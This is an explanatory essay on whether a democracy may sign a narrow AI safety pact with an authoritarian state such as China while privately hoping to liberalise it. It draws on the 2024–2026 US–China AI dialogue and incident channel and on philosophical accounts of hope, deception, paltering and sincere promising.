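# May democracies sign AI safety pacts with authoritarian states while hoping to change their values?

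## What is a narrow AI safety pact, and what might a democracy hope it changes?

A narrow AI safety pact is an agreement between rival states that aims only to prevent specified AI catastrophes and does not address how each state governs itself. In September 2026, the United States and China announced the nearest thing to one, a regular dialogue on artificial intelligence and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. A democracy that enters such a pact with an authoritarian state may hope, though the text does not mention it, that years of working together will move the partner's political values towards liberal and democratic ones, a change called value convergence. People disagree about whether this hope is honest, and much of the disagreement concerns the difference between wanting a change and acting to produce one.

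### What Washington and Beijing agreed

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, but produced no joint statement or shared project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American export controls on chips. Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) argues that this was not easy to agree on, since Beijing is habitually sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk and Russia had opposed similar wording in multilateral bodies.

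Formal talks then lapsed until Donald Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the two leaders had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", in the English version given by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Trump was less enthusiastic, telling Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that countries in the middle of a race find it hard to put them up. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted a protocol of best practices that would keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The newsletter AI Safety China noted at the time that Beijing had published nothing on the dialogue's scope.

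The United States first proposed the incident channel. Bessent raised it with Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and the proposal did not include chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry said that month's trade talks included a first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi made a state visit to Washington within days. The White House published the results of the visit late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government confirmed them the next day.

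ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both governments' official texts. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", in which the two countries would discuss the technology's dangers and its benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". It also announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" with the same purpose, put the next exchange "in November 2026", and confirmed the same channel for "AI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all artificial intelligence. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, but the State Council kept using "AI", as did *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) from Xinhua, the state news agency.

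Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the White House did not say what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it just as unclear what notice each side would have to give the other. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, describes a summit without major breakthroughs and a one-page Chinese statement with little detail.

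Little has been published about the exchange due in November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare how they evaluate and test advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. In the official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Xi calls on both countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump lists superintelligence with farm goods and energy as a field for cooperation. The account does not mention the dialogue, the incident channel or weapons.

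The Americans gave more detail. Bessent said on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump said the same day that he and Xi would draw up AI safety rules together, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). Eight days later, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). None of these accounts describes officials meeting to compare testing methods. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

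The arrangement clearly meets half of the definition, because it leaves each country's political system alone. But it hardly specifies a catastrophe, and it is only loosely a pact, since it consists of two parallel press statements and an understanding that one side has described on television.

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence, published a far more demanding draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It uses "superintelligence" in the older sense of AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training any model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor training runs from 10^22 upwards. It would move large stocks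 of AI chips into declared facilities where the other side could check their use, and outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. The researchers assume that the parties do not trust each other, and they concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

Even that treaty would not tell a government how to hold elections or run its courts. But it would bring foreign inspectors into data centres and limit what scientists may study, which would give a signatory much more opportunity to influence its partner than a telephone line would.

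### What could converge

"Convergence" can refer to at least three different things, and the word causes trouble when speakers slide between them.

The partners' beliefs about risk could converge, so that two governments that once disagreed about whether an AI system might escape control come to fear the same accidents. There is already some common ground. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, as saying that both sides have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, even though both also prize AI as a means of competing. Safety norms could converge too. These are the working rules for which tests a developer runs before release, who hears about a failure and who may stop a system. Bessent's proposed exchange on testing aims at this kind of convergence. Political values could also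 converge, with an authoritarian partner coming to accept, for example, a freer press or courts that can rule against the government.

A democracy may want its partner to fear the same accidents and run the same tests, but these are openly stated aims of the pact. The charge of deception applies only to the hope that the partner's political values will move closer to the democracy's own. The partner has not agreed to change those values, would very probably refuse if asked, and may see such a change as a threat to the regime's survival.

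The border is less clear in practice. A rule that lets engineers report a dangerous failure without fear of punishment is a safety norm, but it is also a small protection for people who bring bad news to the powerful. Beijing seems alert to this overlap. When a reporter asked in November about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries, the foreign ministry's Mao Ning said that nobody should draw ideological lines in this field, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026).

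Three terms from political theory describe where a pact might lead. The American philosopher John Rawls used two of them in *Political Liberalism* (1993). A *modus vivendi* is an arrangement that each side keeps because it serves its interests under the present balance of power. Rawls's example is a treaty between states at odds, which either may abandon when conditions change. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) describes the May summit in similar terms, as the start of a period of managing tensions and limiting risks while the core conflicts remain.

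In an *overlapping consensus*, the parties agree on shared principles, and each accepts them for moral reasons drawn from its own outlook. An American liberal might hold that humans must command weapons because someone must be accountable to the victims, while a Chinese official might base the same rule on the Party's duty to protect the people. A democracy could therefore hope that a pact will grow from a bargain into a moral commitment without the two sides' values converging.

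*Spillover* happens when cooperation on one technical matter leads to cooperation or agreement on others. The political scientist Ernst Haas made the idea famous in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), which studied how six countries that had pooled their coal and steel went on to pool more. Some analysts interviewed by ABC News expect a mild version with China, in which modest steps on AI make deeper diplomatic ties possible. For values to converge, spillover would have to reach much further, from the laboratory into domestic politics.

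### Four grades of hope

On the standard philosophical account, to hope for something is to want it and to think it possible but not certain. Luc Bovens argued in "The Value of Hope" (1999) that hoping also involves mental imaging, which means spending some thought on the outcome. If a host is fond of a guest and knows she might come, but never thinks of her all evening, he has hardly been hoping for her. For governments, the nearest equivalent to mental imaging is perhaps when officials write scenario papers and brief ministers on how a partner might look in twenty years.

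In *How We Hope* (2013), Adrienne Martin argues that hope involves more than desire and probability. She compares two patients who enter the same trial of an experimental cancer drug. They want a cure equally and accept the same tiny odds, but one joins mainly to help future patients, while the other joins because she might be the one the drug saves. Martin thinks they differ in what they do with the desire. The second patient treats her slim chance as good enough to let her wish for a cure count as a reason for her plans as well as her feelings.

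Martin's discussion of patients suggests a first distinction among hopeful states. A state has a *bare hope* when it wants convergence and thinks it possible but does nothing to bring it about. It has a *motivating hope* when the prospect of convergence is one of its reasons for signing but shapes none of the terms. In two further grades, the hope also shapes policy. In a *convergence plan*, the state chooses terms, or its conduct under the pact, in order to change the partner's values. In a *pretext*, the state uses safety as a cover for its real purpose of changing the partner.

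It is hard to distinguish a hope that motivates signing from a plan. A critic can fairly say that a state which signs partly so that its partner will liberalise has already used the signature as a means. Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) helps here because it identifies an intention by its role in a person's later thinking. Someone who intends to be in Boston tonight has to work out how to get there, rules out conflicting plans, and watches for obstacles and adjusts.

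Somebody who buys a lottery ticket only because it might win does not intend to win in Bratman's sense. Once she has paid, she has nothing left to plan, she can accept a job that a millionaire would turn down, and she does not adjust her efforts to make winning more likely. Similarly, a hope can explain why a state signed a pact and then have no effect on what it does afterwards. This does not fully answer the critic, since signing a treaty, unlike buying a ticket, affects somebody else. But an observer can look for signs that the hope still guides the state after it signs.

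Bratman also uses two cases to distinguish what an agent intends from what it merely expects. One pilot means to bomb a school to terrorise the enemy. Another means to bomb a munitions plant and knows that the blast will kill the children next door. Suppose each considers a troop movement that would alert the enemy and lead it to evacuate the school. The terror bomber has to reject the movement because it would wreck his plan, but the other pilot is free to order it. In the same way, a government may predict that a safety pact will liberalise its partner's politics without planning for that to happen. It is planning for that change once it starts to turn down otherwise sensible options because they would prevent it.

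Officials within a state may also support the same pact for different reasons. A Treasury secretary may want fewer accidents while a colleague in the foreign ministry thinks about reform, and the cabinet that approves the pact may never discuss the difference. It seems most sensible to judge a state by the reasons that actually led it to sign and shaped the terms. That judgment will sometimes be uncertain, even to the officials involved.

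### One pact at each grade

Suppose a democracy and an authoritarian state sign a pact with three clauses. Each government must report a serious AI incident to the other within 72 hours. Evaluators from each country visit the other's leading laboratories twice a year. Each government publishes the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make biological weapons.

With a bare hope, the democracy's foreign minister would be delighted if the visits gradually made the partner less secretive, and she has told her staff so. But the safety case was enough to win the vote, and all the clauses and visits would stay the same if she lost that hope.

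Now suppose that the vote was close. Several ministers feared that visiting evaluators would carry secrets home, but they supported the pact because they thought contact might open up the partner's politics. The hope has become a motivating one, though the pact's text is the same. After signing, the government feels free to impose new chip controls that will anger the partner's engineers, and nobody tracks whether the regime is softening.

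Under a convergence plan, negotiators draft the pact differently. They ask which evaluators would make the deepest impression, press for visits that include young engineers and an evening seminar on how whistleblowers work in a free country, and hold out for publication in the partner's own newspapers. When the trade ministry proposes a sanction that would close the laboratories to visitors, the foreign ministry blocks it to protect the seminars. When an official reports two years later that attendance has fallen, the government moves the visits to another city. This conduct shows all of Bratman's marks of intention. The government may still care a great deal about safety, since it can have two purposes at once.

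A pact is a pretext when the democracy wants the access it brings, and either does not much believe in the danger the pact describes or already has better protection against it. One way to find out would be to offer the same protection without any contact, for example through sensors on chips that report automatically. A government with a convergence plan would regret losing the contact but would probably accept. A government using the pact as a pretext would find a reason to refuse, because the offer removes the only thing it wanted.

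We can also test each clause by asking whether it would stay if it had no political effect. The 72-hour report plainly would, because a government wants to know quickly that a dangerous system is loose, whatever the warning does for free speech abroad. The visits would stay too, because paper reports are easy to falsify, but the evening seminar would go. Publication is harder to judge. The two governments could protect each other about as well by sharing results confidentially, which suggests that the public version is there for its political effect. But outside scientists catch errors that officials miss, and other countries need the warnings too. Whether publication would stay depends on what the negotiators would have settled for.

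The test misses some cases. Suppose two versions of a clause are equally good for safety, and a government picks one because it is more likely to liberalise the partner. The clause passes because the government would have kept some version of it anyway, even though it chose the wording to promote convergence. The test therefore has to be applied to the choice between versions as well. Much of a convergence plan may also lie outside the text, for instance in the guest lists. And a clause can pass without being about safety at all. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials have recommended the renewed talks because they give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. A government that wanted visits for the sake of intelligence would keep them even if they had no political effect.

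The incident channel and the exchange on testing in the September 2026 terms would both be worth having even if China's politics never changed. Nothing in the published text suggests a plan to bring China's values closer to those of a democracy, though the text is so short that it could hardly have shown one.

### Who has voiced the hope

No government has publicly said that it hopes an AI safety agreement will make China more liberal. American officials have given other reasons. Bessent has spoken of keeping models from non-state actors, and in his November speech he spoke of preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems", taking the existence of two systems for granted. He added that the two countries' approaches "will not always converge", The Straits Times reported. He was talking about policy in general, so he wasn't formally disclaiming a hope of changing China's values, but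 the remark would be odd from someone who expected them to change.

After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", in a statement that Stan quotes. He was worried about one kind of spillover, international control over American AI, and did not mention Chinese politics.

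On the Chinese side, Ambassador Xie Feng spoke at the same New York dinner as Bessent and described the relationship as one of peaceful coexistence, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). When a reporter suggested that the new mechanism followed the narrower American approach, Guo Jiakun replied that China still wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). Geopolitechs adds that China has treated AI talks partly as a way to steady its whole relationship with Washington. Both sides have purposes beyond avoiding accidents, and neither seems troubled by that.

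Outside government, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, comes closest to voicing the hope. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposed that a coalition of democracies take a clear lead in AI, keep chips from its adversaries, and share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy. Eventually even the strongest adversaries would do better to accept the bargain than to keep competing, and the result, he hoped, could be an "eternal 1991". This is an open strategy of pressure and reward, with China as the likely last holdout, rather than a private hope about a partner in a safety pact. When Amodei announced a slowdown of AI development in September 2026, the arguments about China that ABC News quoted concerned national security and the danger that Chinese companies might pull ahead.

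A government that says nothing about hoping to change an authoritarian partner's values could lack that hope or be hiding it. For now, then, the question is more about what a democracy may do than about what any democracy is known to have done.

### The positions

Some would say that a democracy may legitimately hope its partner's values will change, because the partner gets every protection the pact promises whatever the democracy would like to see in thirty years. Diplomats everywhere hope that agreements will do some good beyond their terms. This defence is strongest when the democracy only hopes for change, and it gets harder to sustain the closer that hope comes to a convergence plan, because such a plan alters what the partner receives.

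Others would call it bad faith. The authoritarian government believes it is making a deal about accidents, and it might not sign if it knew the other side was counting on the deal to weaken its hold on power. The accusation is more serious if the democracy has also given a non-transformation assurance, a public statement that it does not seek to change the other state's political system. The accuser has to show that keeping quiet about a wish can wrong somebody even when the wish does not affect the pact's terms.

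Another objection, which has little to do with honesty, is that a democracy misunderstands the pact's purpose if it values the pact for how it may change the partner. The purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, which is worth doing even between states that will never resemble each other. Such a democracy may also lose interest in the pact when the partner fails to change, even though the danger from AI is as great as ever.

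## Does keeping the hope private deceive the partner?

A government that privately hopes its partner will become more liberal, and never mentions it, has not lied, but it may have deceived its partner. Philosophers disagree about when silence amounts to deception, and the answer also depends on what else the government has told the partner. In *The Administration's Approach to the People's Republic of China*, Antony Blinken (2022), then American secretary of state, said that the United States did not seek to transform China's political system. After such a statement, keeping quiet about a hope for political change may be deceptive even if it was not before.

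### Lying, misleading, deceiving and withholding

James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reviews the competing definitions. On the traditional definition, a person lies when she tells somebody something she believes to be false and intends him to believe it. She has to make a statement, so strictly speaking there are no lies of omission. She has still lied even if he doesn't believe her.

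People can also mislead by telling the truth. Jennifer Saul (2021), in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, imagines someone who wants an audience to think, falsely, that she is an expert on statistics. She would be lying if she said she was one, but if she says only that she has appeared on a United Nations statistical panel, which is true, she deliberately misleads them. Negotiation researchers call this paltering.

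Thomas Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts* defines deception roughly as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. This can be done without words, as in Immanuel Kant's example of someone who packs a bag in plain view so that others will think he is leaving on a journey. On most accounts, keeping a false belief alive also counts as deception. Unlike lying, deception requires that someone actually be misled.

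Withholding information leaves someone ignorant, not mistaken. A person who has no idea what the capital of Estonia is has no false belief about it, unlike a person who thinks it is Riga. Mahon argues that preventing someone from learning a truth keeps him in the dark but need not deceive him. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan took a broader view in 1977, holding that people can deceive by omission when they allow someone to go on without a true belief. Their definition best supports the charge that keeping the hope private is deceptive, but it would also count any negotiator who keeps her lowest price to herself as a deceiver. Anyone who adopts it still has to explain which omissions are wrong.

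Under the more common definition of deception, a democracy's silence deceives its partner only if the democracy intentionally caused or sustained one of the partner's false beliefs.

### What the partner would have to get wrong

The pact in the earlier example requires 72-hour incident reports, laboratory visits and published test results. If the democracy says nothing about politics, and only hopes for liberalisation without doing anything to bring it about, the partner could mistakenly believe that nobody in the democracy's government wants it to liberalise. But the pact gives the partner no reason to believe this, because a promise to report accidents is not evidence of what the democracy would like to see in thirty years.

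If the hope was also a reason for signing, the partner could mistakenly believe that the cabinet backed the pact only because it feared accidents, and the democracy may have contributed to that mistake. Suppose a minister tells reporters that the cabinet backed the pact because AI accidents do not stop at borders. She has misled the reporters if she chose that explanation to keep them from asking about colleagues who were hoping for reform, and she has lied if she adds that there was no other reason. Simply announcing the vote would be neither misleading nor a lie.

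A convergence plan, in which the democracy chooses terms in order to change its partner, is much harder to keep private without deception, because negotiators have to explain their proposals. Suppose the partner's delegate asks why the visits must include young engineers. The democracy's negotiator replies that young engineers run most of the tests, which is true but isn't why he asked for them. He has deceived the delegate without lying, because the delegate now believes, as he intended, that the request is a safety measure. The negotiator could have avoided this by presenting the evening seminar on whistleblowing as an exchange about politics and letting the partner turn it down.

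A government that uses safety as a pretext can deceive its partner simply by signing. Such a pact would normally open by stating that both parties want to prevent a catastrophe. A government that cares little about preventing one, and signs to get its people into foreign laboratories, has signed a false statement of its purpose.

### Does a signature imply that safety is the only reason?

A critic could argue that careful wording isn't enough to clear a government of deception if the hope is part of why it signs. People also communicate by what they leave out. In an example from the philosopher Paul Grice, a professor recommends a student by praising only his English and his attendance, and the reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy. Alex Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, adapts the example so that the student is brilliant and the professor wants to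 push her out of academia. Barber argues that a speaker can be dishonest by expressing a falsehood, whether he states it or only insinuates it. On this view, a government that signs a pact listing several reasons, all about accidents, might be insinuating that it has no others.

The comparison fails because the two documents have different conventions. Referees are supposed to mention philosophical talent if there is any, so leaving it out implies that the candidate has none. Nobody expects a treaty to list its signatories' motives. Governments sign agreements to please voters, gain prestige or learn about a rival, without stating these motives in the text. Washington and Beijing both have purposes in their AI talks beyond avoiding accidents, and it would be strange to accuse either side of deception for that. By signing, a government does imply that it accepts the obligations and takes the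 stated danger seriously, and a government motivated by the hope of changing its partner's values can honestly imply both.

The case is different when officials set out to create a false impression and try to avoid blame by saying only what is literally true. Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that this makes the deception no better morally. In one of her cases, a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him healthy yesterday but knows he has since been killed. The doctor could lie and say "He's fine", or could say "I saw him yesterday and he was fine". Saul thinks the second answer is no better than the lie, because the doctor has the same motive and produces the same false belief.

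Barber objects that method sometimes matters even when motive and outcome are the same. If I want your bicycle, I should ask for it rather than take it at night, even if you would never suspect a theft. But he agrees with Saul that the difference between stating a falsehood and insinuating one is morally trivial. Both Barber's and Saul's views count against the remark about young engineers.

Misleading the partner with true statements may also backfire. *Artful paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) reports two pilot studies and six experiments, which found that the practice was common in negotiations. People who did it tended to focus on the truth of what they had said, while the people they misled focused on the false impression. A negotiator who has told no lies may therefore be surprised by how angry the partner is when the plan comes out.

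### Facts that would change the partner's mind

A critic could also object to the silence itself, whatever the democracy implied. The authoritarian government might refuse to sign if it knew about the hope, and perhaps a government owes its partner any fact that would change the partner's decision.

There is good evidence that China cares about this. The Washington Times (2022) reported that Blinken's statement about China's political system reflected one of several key demands that Chinese officials had made to his deputy, Wendy Sherman, as conditions for better relations. Governments usually press for assurances only about things that matter to them.

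Negotiators often withhold facts that would change the other side's decision. A house buyer would change her offer if she knew the lowest price the seller would take, but hardly anyone thinks the seller must tell her. She has a much stronger claim to know about a leak behind the wall, because the leak is part of what she is buying, while the lowest price is a fact about the seller. A convergence plan resembles the leak, since the partner receives visits and seminars that the democracy designed to influence the partner's politics. A bare or motivating hope doesn't change the terms, and any visits will have the same effect on the partner's politics whether or not the democracy's foreign minister hopes for it.

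The critic can fairly reply that even if the hope has no effect on the terms, it may help predict what the democracy will do later. A state that hopes its partner will change may act on that hope when it sees an opportunity, such as a succession crisis, and by then its evaluators will already be inside the laboratories. This gives the partner a good reason to want to know about the hope. It is less clear that the democracy has a duty to tell, because rivals always have reason to want to know about each other's future conduct. The partner can ask about the hope, and it can protect itself through the terms by limiting who visits and keeping the right to end the visits.

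In *Lying and Deception*, a review of Carson's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Mahon quotes Carson's view that withholding information can be deception when there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional duty to provide it. Carson says that a tax adviser who knows of a large exemption and does not mention it deceives her client, because the client now believes there is nothing more to save. Mahon doubts this, because the adviser may have failed badly in her duty without intending her client to believe anything false. For a state, the disagreement is mostly about what to call the wrong, because both philosophers start from a duty to inform. The adviser has that duty because she works for her client, but everyone in a negotiation between rivals knows that the other side's negotiator does not work for them.

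In *Promoting Honesty in Negotiation*, Cramton and Dees (1993) describe an attitude that negotiators tend to hold, which they call the mutual trust perspective. Roughly, people feel bound to be honest with those they have reason to trust to be honest in return. That would excuse a great deal of concealment between Washington and Beijing. But Cramton and Dees say they are reporting this attitude, not defending it as a philosophical position, so it explains guarded bargaining better than it justifies it.

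Carson's moral test is a version of the Golden Rule. Anyone who says an act is permissible cannot consistently object when someone does the same to them in relevantly similar circumstances. Suppose Chinese officials agreed to the incident channel with the United States while hoping the Americans who worked with them would come to admire one-party government. Blinken said in 2022 that Beijing thinks its model is better, so this hope would surprise nobody in Washington. It is hard to imagine the United States complaining that China had failed to disclose it.

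Suppose Chinese negotiators chose which American engineers to invite by asking who would be easiest to win over. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) lists "destructive propaganda and influence operations, cultural subversion" among the threats it wants to protect the country from. A government that holds this view would probably object to how the engineers were chosen, so it cannot comfortably run a secret convergence plan of its own.

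### Promises between rivals

The charge has more force when it is about trust. Seana Shiffrin (2019), in *Lying, Reciprocity, and Free Speech*, argues that people need to be able to rely on their adversaries to say what they think, "especially during the heat of conflict". Without that trust, they can end the conflict only by force. She objects to lies even when they harm or fool no one, because a liar acts on a motive that would make it irrational to trust speakers if everybody openly acted on it. She also does not think that an adversary's lies give anyone permission to lie back.

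In his review of Shiffrin's book *Speech Matters*, Robert Simpson (2015) explains that she thinks even some promises made under threat can bind, because a binding promise gives enemies a way to start rebuilding their relationship.

Sissela Bok, who wrote *Lying* (1978), told the broadcaster Bill Moyers in the interview *Sissela Bok* that lying is a way of gaining power over other people by manipulating them. According to *A Strategy for Peace*, a Los Angeles Times review of her book on the threat of nuclear war, Bok distinguishes rational distrust, which leads states to useful agreements such as on-site inspection, from irrational distrust, which only makes the adversary more distrustful.

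Her distinction suggests that a pact can survive much suspicion so long as inspectors can check what matters. But an incident channel depends on claims that nobody can check in time. If an American official calls Beijing to say that a system attacking Chinese networks escaped from a private company without the Pentagon's involvement, the Chinese have to decide within hours whether to believe the official. They will find that harder to believe if they have recently learned that the American government lied about why it wanted the laboratory visits.

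This is a strong argument against lying to a partner or running a concealed plan, but it does not show that a democracy must disclose its hopes. On the usual analysis, which John Searle set out in *Speech Acts* (1969), a promise is sincere if the person making it intends to keep it. The reason for making the promise does not affect its sincerity. A father who promises to teach his estranged son to drive, hoping the lessons will bring them closer, promises sincerely if he means to give the lessons. Likewise, a democracy that promises to report incidents within 72 hours is sincere if it means to do so, even if it also hopes the pact will change its partner's values.

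The government's hope could still make its promise insincere. Suppose the government intends to keep reporting only while the partner's values seem to be changing as it hopes, but the pact contains no such condition. It has then promised more than it intends to do, even if every report so far has arrived on time. The promise is therefore sincere only if the government would keep reporting after giving up the hope.

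Shiffrin herself rejects any general duty to share one's thoughts. She writes that a free thinker must have privacy and control over what to reveal, which is partly why she finds it harder to say when deception is wrong than why lying is wrong. Bok's *Secrets* (1982) similarly holds that a lie needs a justification from the start, while a secret may need none.

Officials need to discuss possibilities that they may never act on, and they would soon stop doing so if they had to report every wish to a foreign rival. This is a reason for privacy even if a government has no inner life to protect and its citizens can demand far more openness from it than from one another.

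If Simpson's criticism of Shiffrin is right, a democracy might be justified in deceiving its partner to get a pact signed when the danger from AI is great enough. Simpson finds Shiffrin too absolute about honesty. He argues that if people can rebuild relations with someone who used violence against them, they can surely do so with someone who tricked them, so the reasons for honesty may give way in an emergency. But this would excuse only deception that the safety terms need. Hiding the purpose of an evening seminar doesn't prevent a catastrophe, and it could lose the democracy the visits that might prevent one.

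### When the partner already suspects

The democracy can also argue that Beijing already knows about its hope. When Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Bali in November 2022, Xi said that neither side should "seek to change or even subvert the other's system", and told the United States to stop saying one thing and doing another (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Bali*, 2022).

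American officials have more or less confirmed the suspicion about the past. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in January 2024 that "efforts, implied or explicit, to shape or change" China over several decades had not succeeded. Chinascope, which follows Chinese state media, reports that the Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, carried a clip of the remark. Private Americans still express such hopes in print. A column in The Washington Times (2025) suggested that some senior Chinese officials might favour democratisation. A government that reads all this is unlikely to believe that nobody in Washington would like China to liberalise, and if it doesn't hold that false belief, nobody has deceived it about the hope.

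This seems to justify staying silent about a bare hope. It does not justify deception in general, though people sometimes argue that rivals expect to be deceived and so cannot complain. Expecting deception is not agreeing to it, just as a tourist who expects taxi drivers to overcharge him has not agreed to pay double. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Carson's objection to a rival definition of lying, under which a notoriously dishonest person could not lie to people he knows distrust him. Carson calls this result odd and unacceptable, and it would let people escape the charge of lying by lying often enough.

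Expecting deception excuses it when people have accepted it as part of what they are doing together, as poker players accept bluffing. China has not accepted deception here. It has repeatedly asked the United States to give an assurance and then to live up to it.

A partner with a general suspicion can also hold false beliefs about particular clauses. The partner's delegate may rightly assume that foreign democrats would like to see his government gone, and still wrongly believe that the list of young engineers is about testing.

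A partner may also be sure that a democracy has a convergence plan when the democracy has only a bare hope. The democracy's silence did not cause this mistake, and the democracy does not want to encourage it, so it is not deceiving the partner. It still has good reason to speak up, and one purpose of a non-transformation assurance is to correct such mistakes. But a government that gives this assurance while secretly trying to change the partner is trying to talk the partner out of a true belief, so it can no longer defend itself by saying that the partner knew the truth all along.

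### What American officials told China

The clearest American example is Blinken's speech at George Washington University on 26 May 2022. "We do not seek to transform China's political system," he said. In the next sentence he said that America's task was to prove, among other things, that "the future belongs to those who believe in freedom". Earlier he had said that the United States could not rely on Beijing to change its trajectory and would instead "shape the strategic environment around Beijing". He denied that the United States sought to change China's political system, but he did not hide which system he hoped would prevail.

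Some listeners doubted even the disclaimer. David Shambaugh (*Gaston Sigur Professor David Shambaugh Authored Article on China US Focus*, 2022) counted the disclaimer among four significant reassurances in the speech, but thought it "highly doubtful" that Beijing would believe them. Li (*Blinken's China Policy Speech*, 2022), writing from a research institute linked to the Chinese state, saw "a new duality" in American policy.

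The two governments published different accounts of the Bali meeting that November. In the Chinese one, Biden says that the United States "respects China's system, and does not seek to change it". The American one, the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2022), has no such sentence. It records Biden raising concerns about Xinjiang, Tibet, Hong Kong and human rights more broadly.

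Biden may still have made the remark, since each government publishes the parts of a conversation it wants people to remember, and the second half of the sentence closely matches what Blinken had already said in public. But the word "respects" goes further than Blinken did, and of these two documents, only the Chinese one reports it. If Biden did give Xi the assurance, leaving it out of the account for Americans also hurts Washington, because it gives Beijing more reason to wonder which audience was hearing the real policy.

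The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses polite untruths such as a servant's "Madam is not at home", which deceives nobody because both people understand it to mean that Madam does not want visitors. A false assurance about political systems would be harmless in the same way only if both governments understood it as a formality, and Xi did not treat it as one. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he told Biden that he took the American "five-noes", a list of things the United States says it does not seek or support, very seriously, and asked the United States to honour its commitments with concrete action.

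The Trump administration's 2025 strategy instead says that the United States seeks good relations with other nations "without imposing on them democratic or other social change" far removed from their past and customs. It adds that there is "nothing inconsistent or hypocritical" in staying on good terms with countries whose systems differ from America's while pressing like-minded friends to uphold shared norms.

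In *The National Security Strategy*, the Washington think tank CSIS expected Beijing to welcome the US strategy's language on non-interference, and thought it might ease Chinese fears that the United States wants to undermine the regime's stability. Chatham House's *Trump's new national security strategy* (2025) points to the contrast with Europe, where the same document expresses optimism about "patriotic European parties" and openly sides with them. The administration still tries to influence other countries' politics, but it has said where it will hold back.

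The 2025 wording is a weaker assurance to China than Blinken's. It names no country. It rules out *imposing* change, which leaves persuasion open, and it covers only change that departs widely from a country's traditions, which leaves room to argue about what those traditions are. The White House also says it wants to exercise "positive influence throughout the world" while respecting other governing systems. Bessent's remark in November 2026 that the two countries' approaches will not always converge is an even weaker assurance.

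The table compares the two kinds of wording with each grade of hope.

| Grade of hope | "We do not seek to change your system" | "We do not impose political change" |
|---|---|---|
| Bare hope | True | True |
| Motivating hope | True on a strict reading, but may mislead | True |
| Convergence plan | False, or misleading at best | True if the plan relies on persuasion alone |
| Pretext | False | True if the government relies on persuasion alone |

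The first column depends mostly on the verb "seek," which means to try to get something. A government with a bare hope is not trying to change its partner. A government with a motivating hope is a borderline case. The sentence is probably true of it too, because it does nothing to produce the change beyond signing a pact whose terms it would have accepted anyway. But suppose the partner asks directly whether political change was one of the government's reasons for signing. If the government answers "We do not seek to change your system," hoping the partner will take that as a no, it is paltering. It would do better to say that its reasons are private and that the terms contain everything it is asking for.

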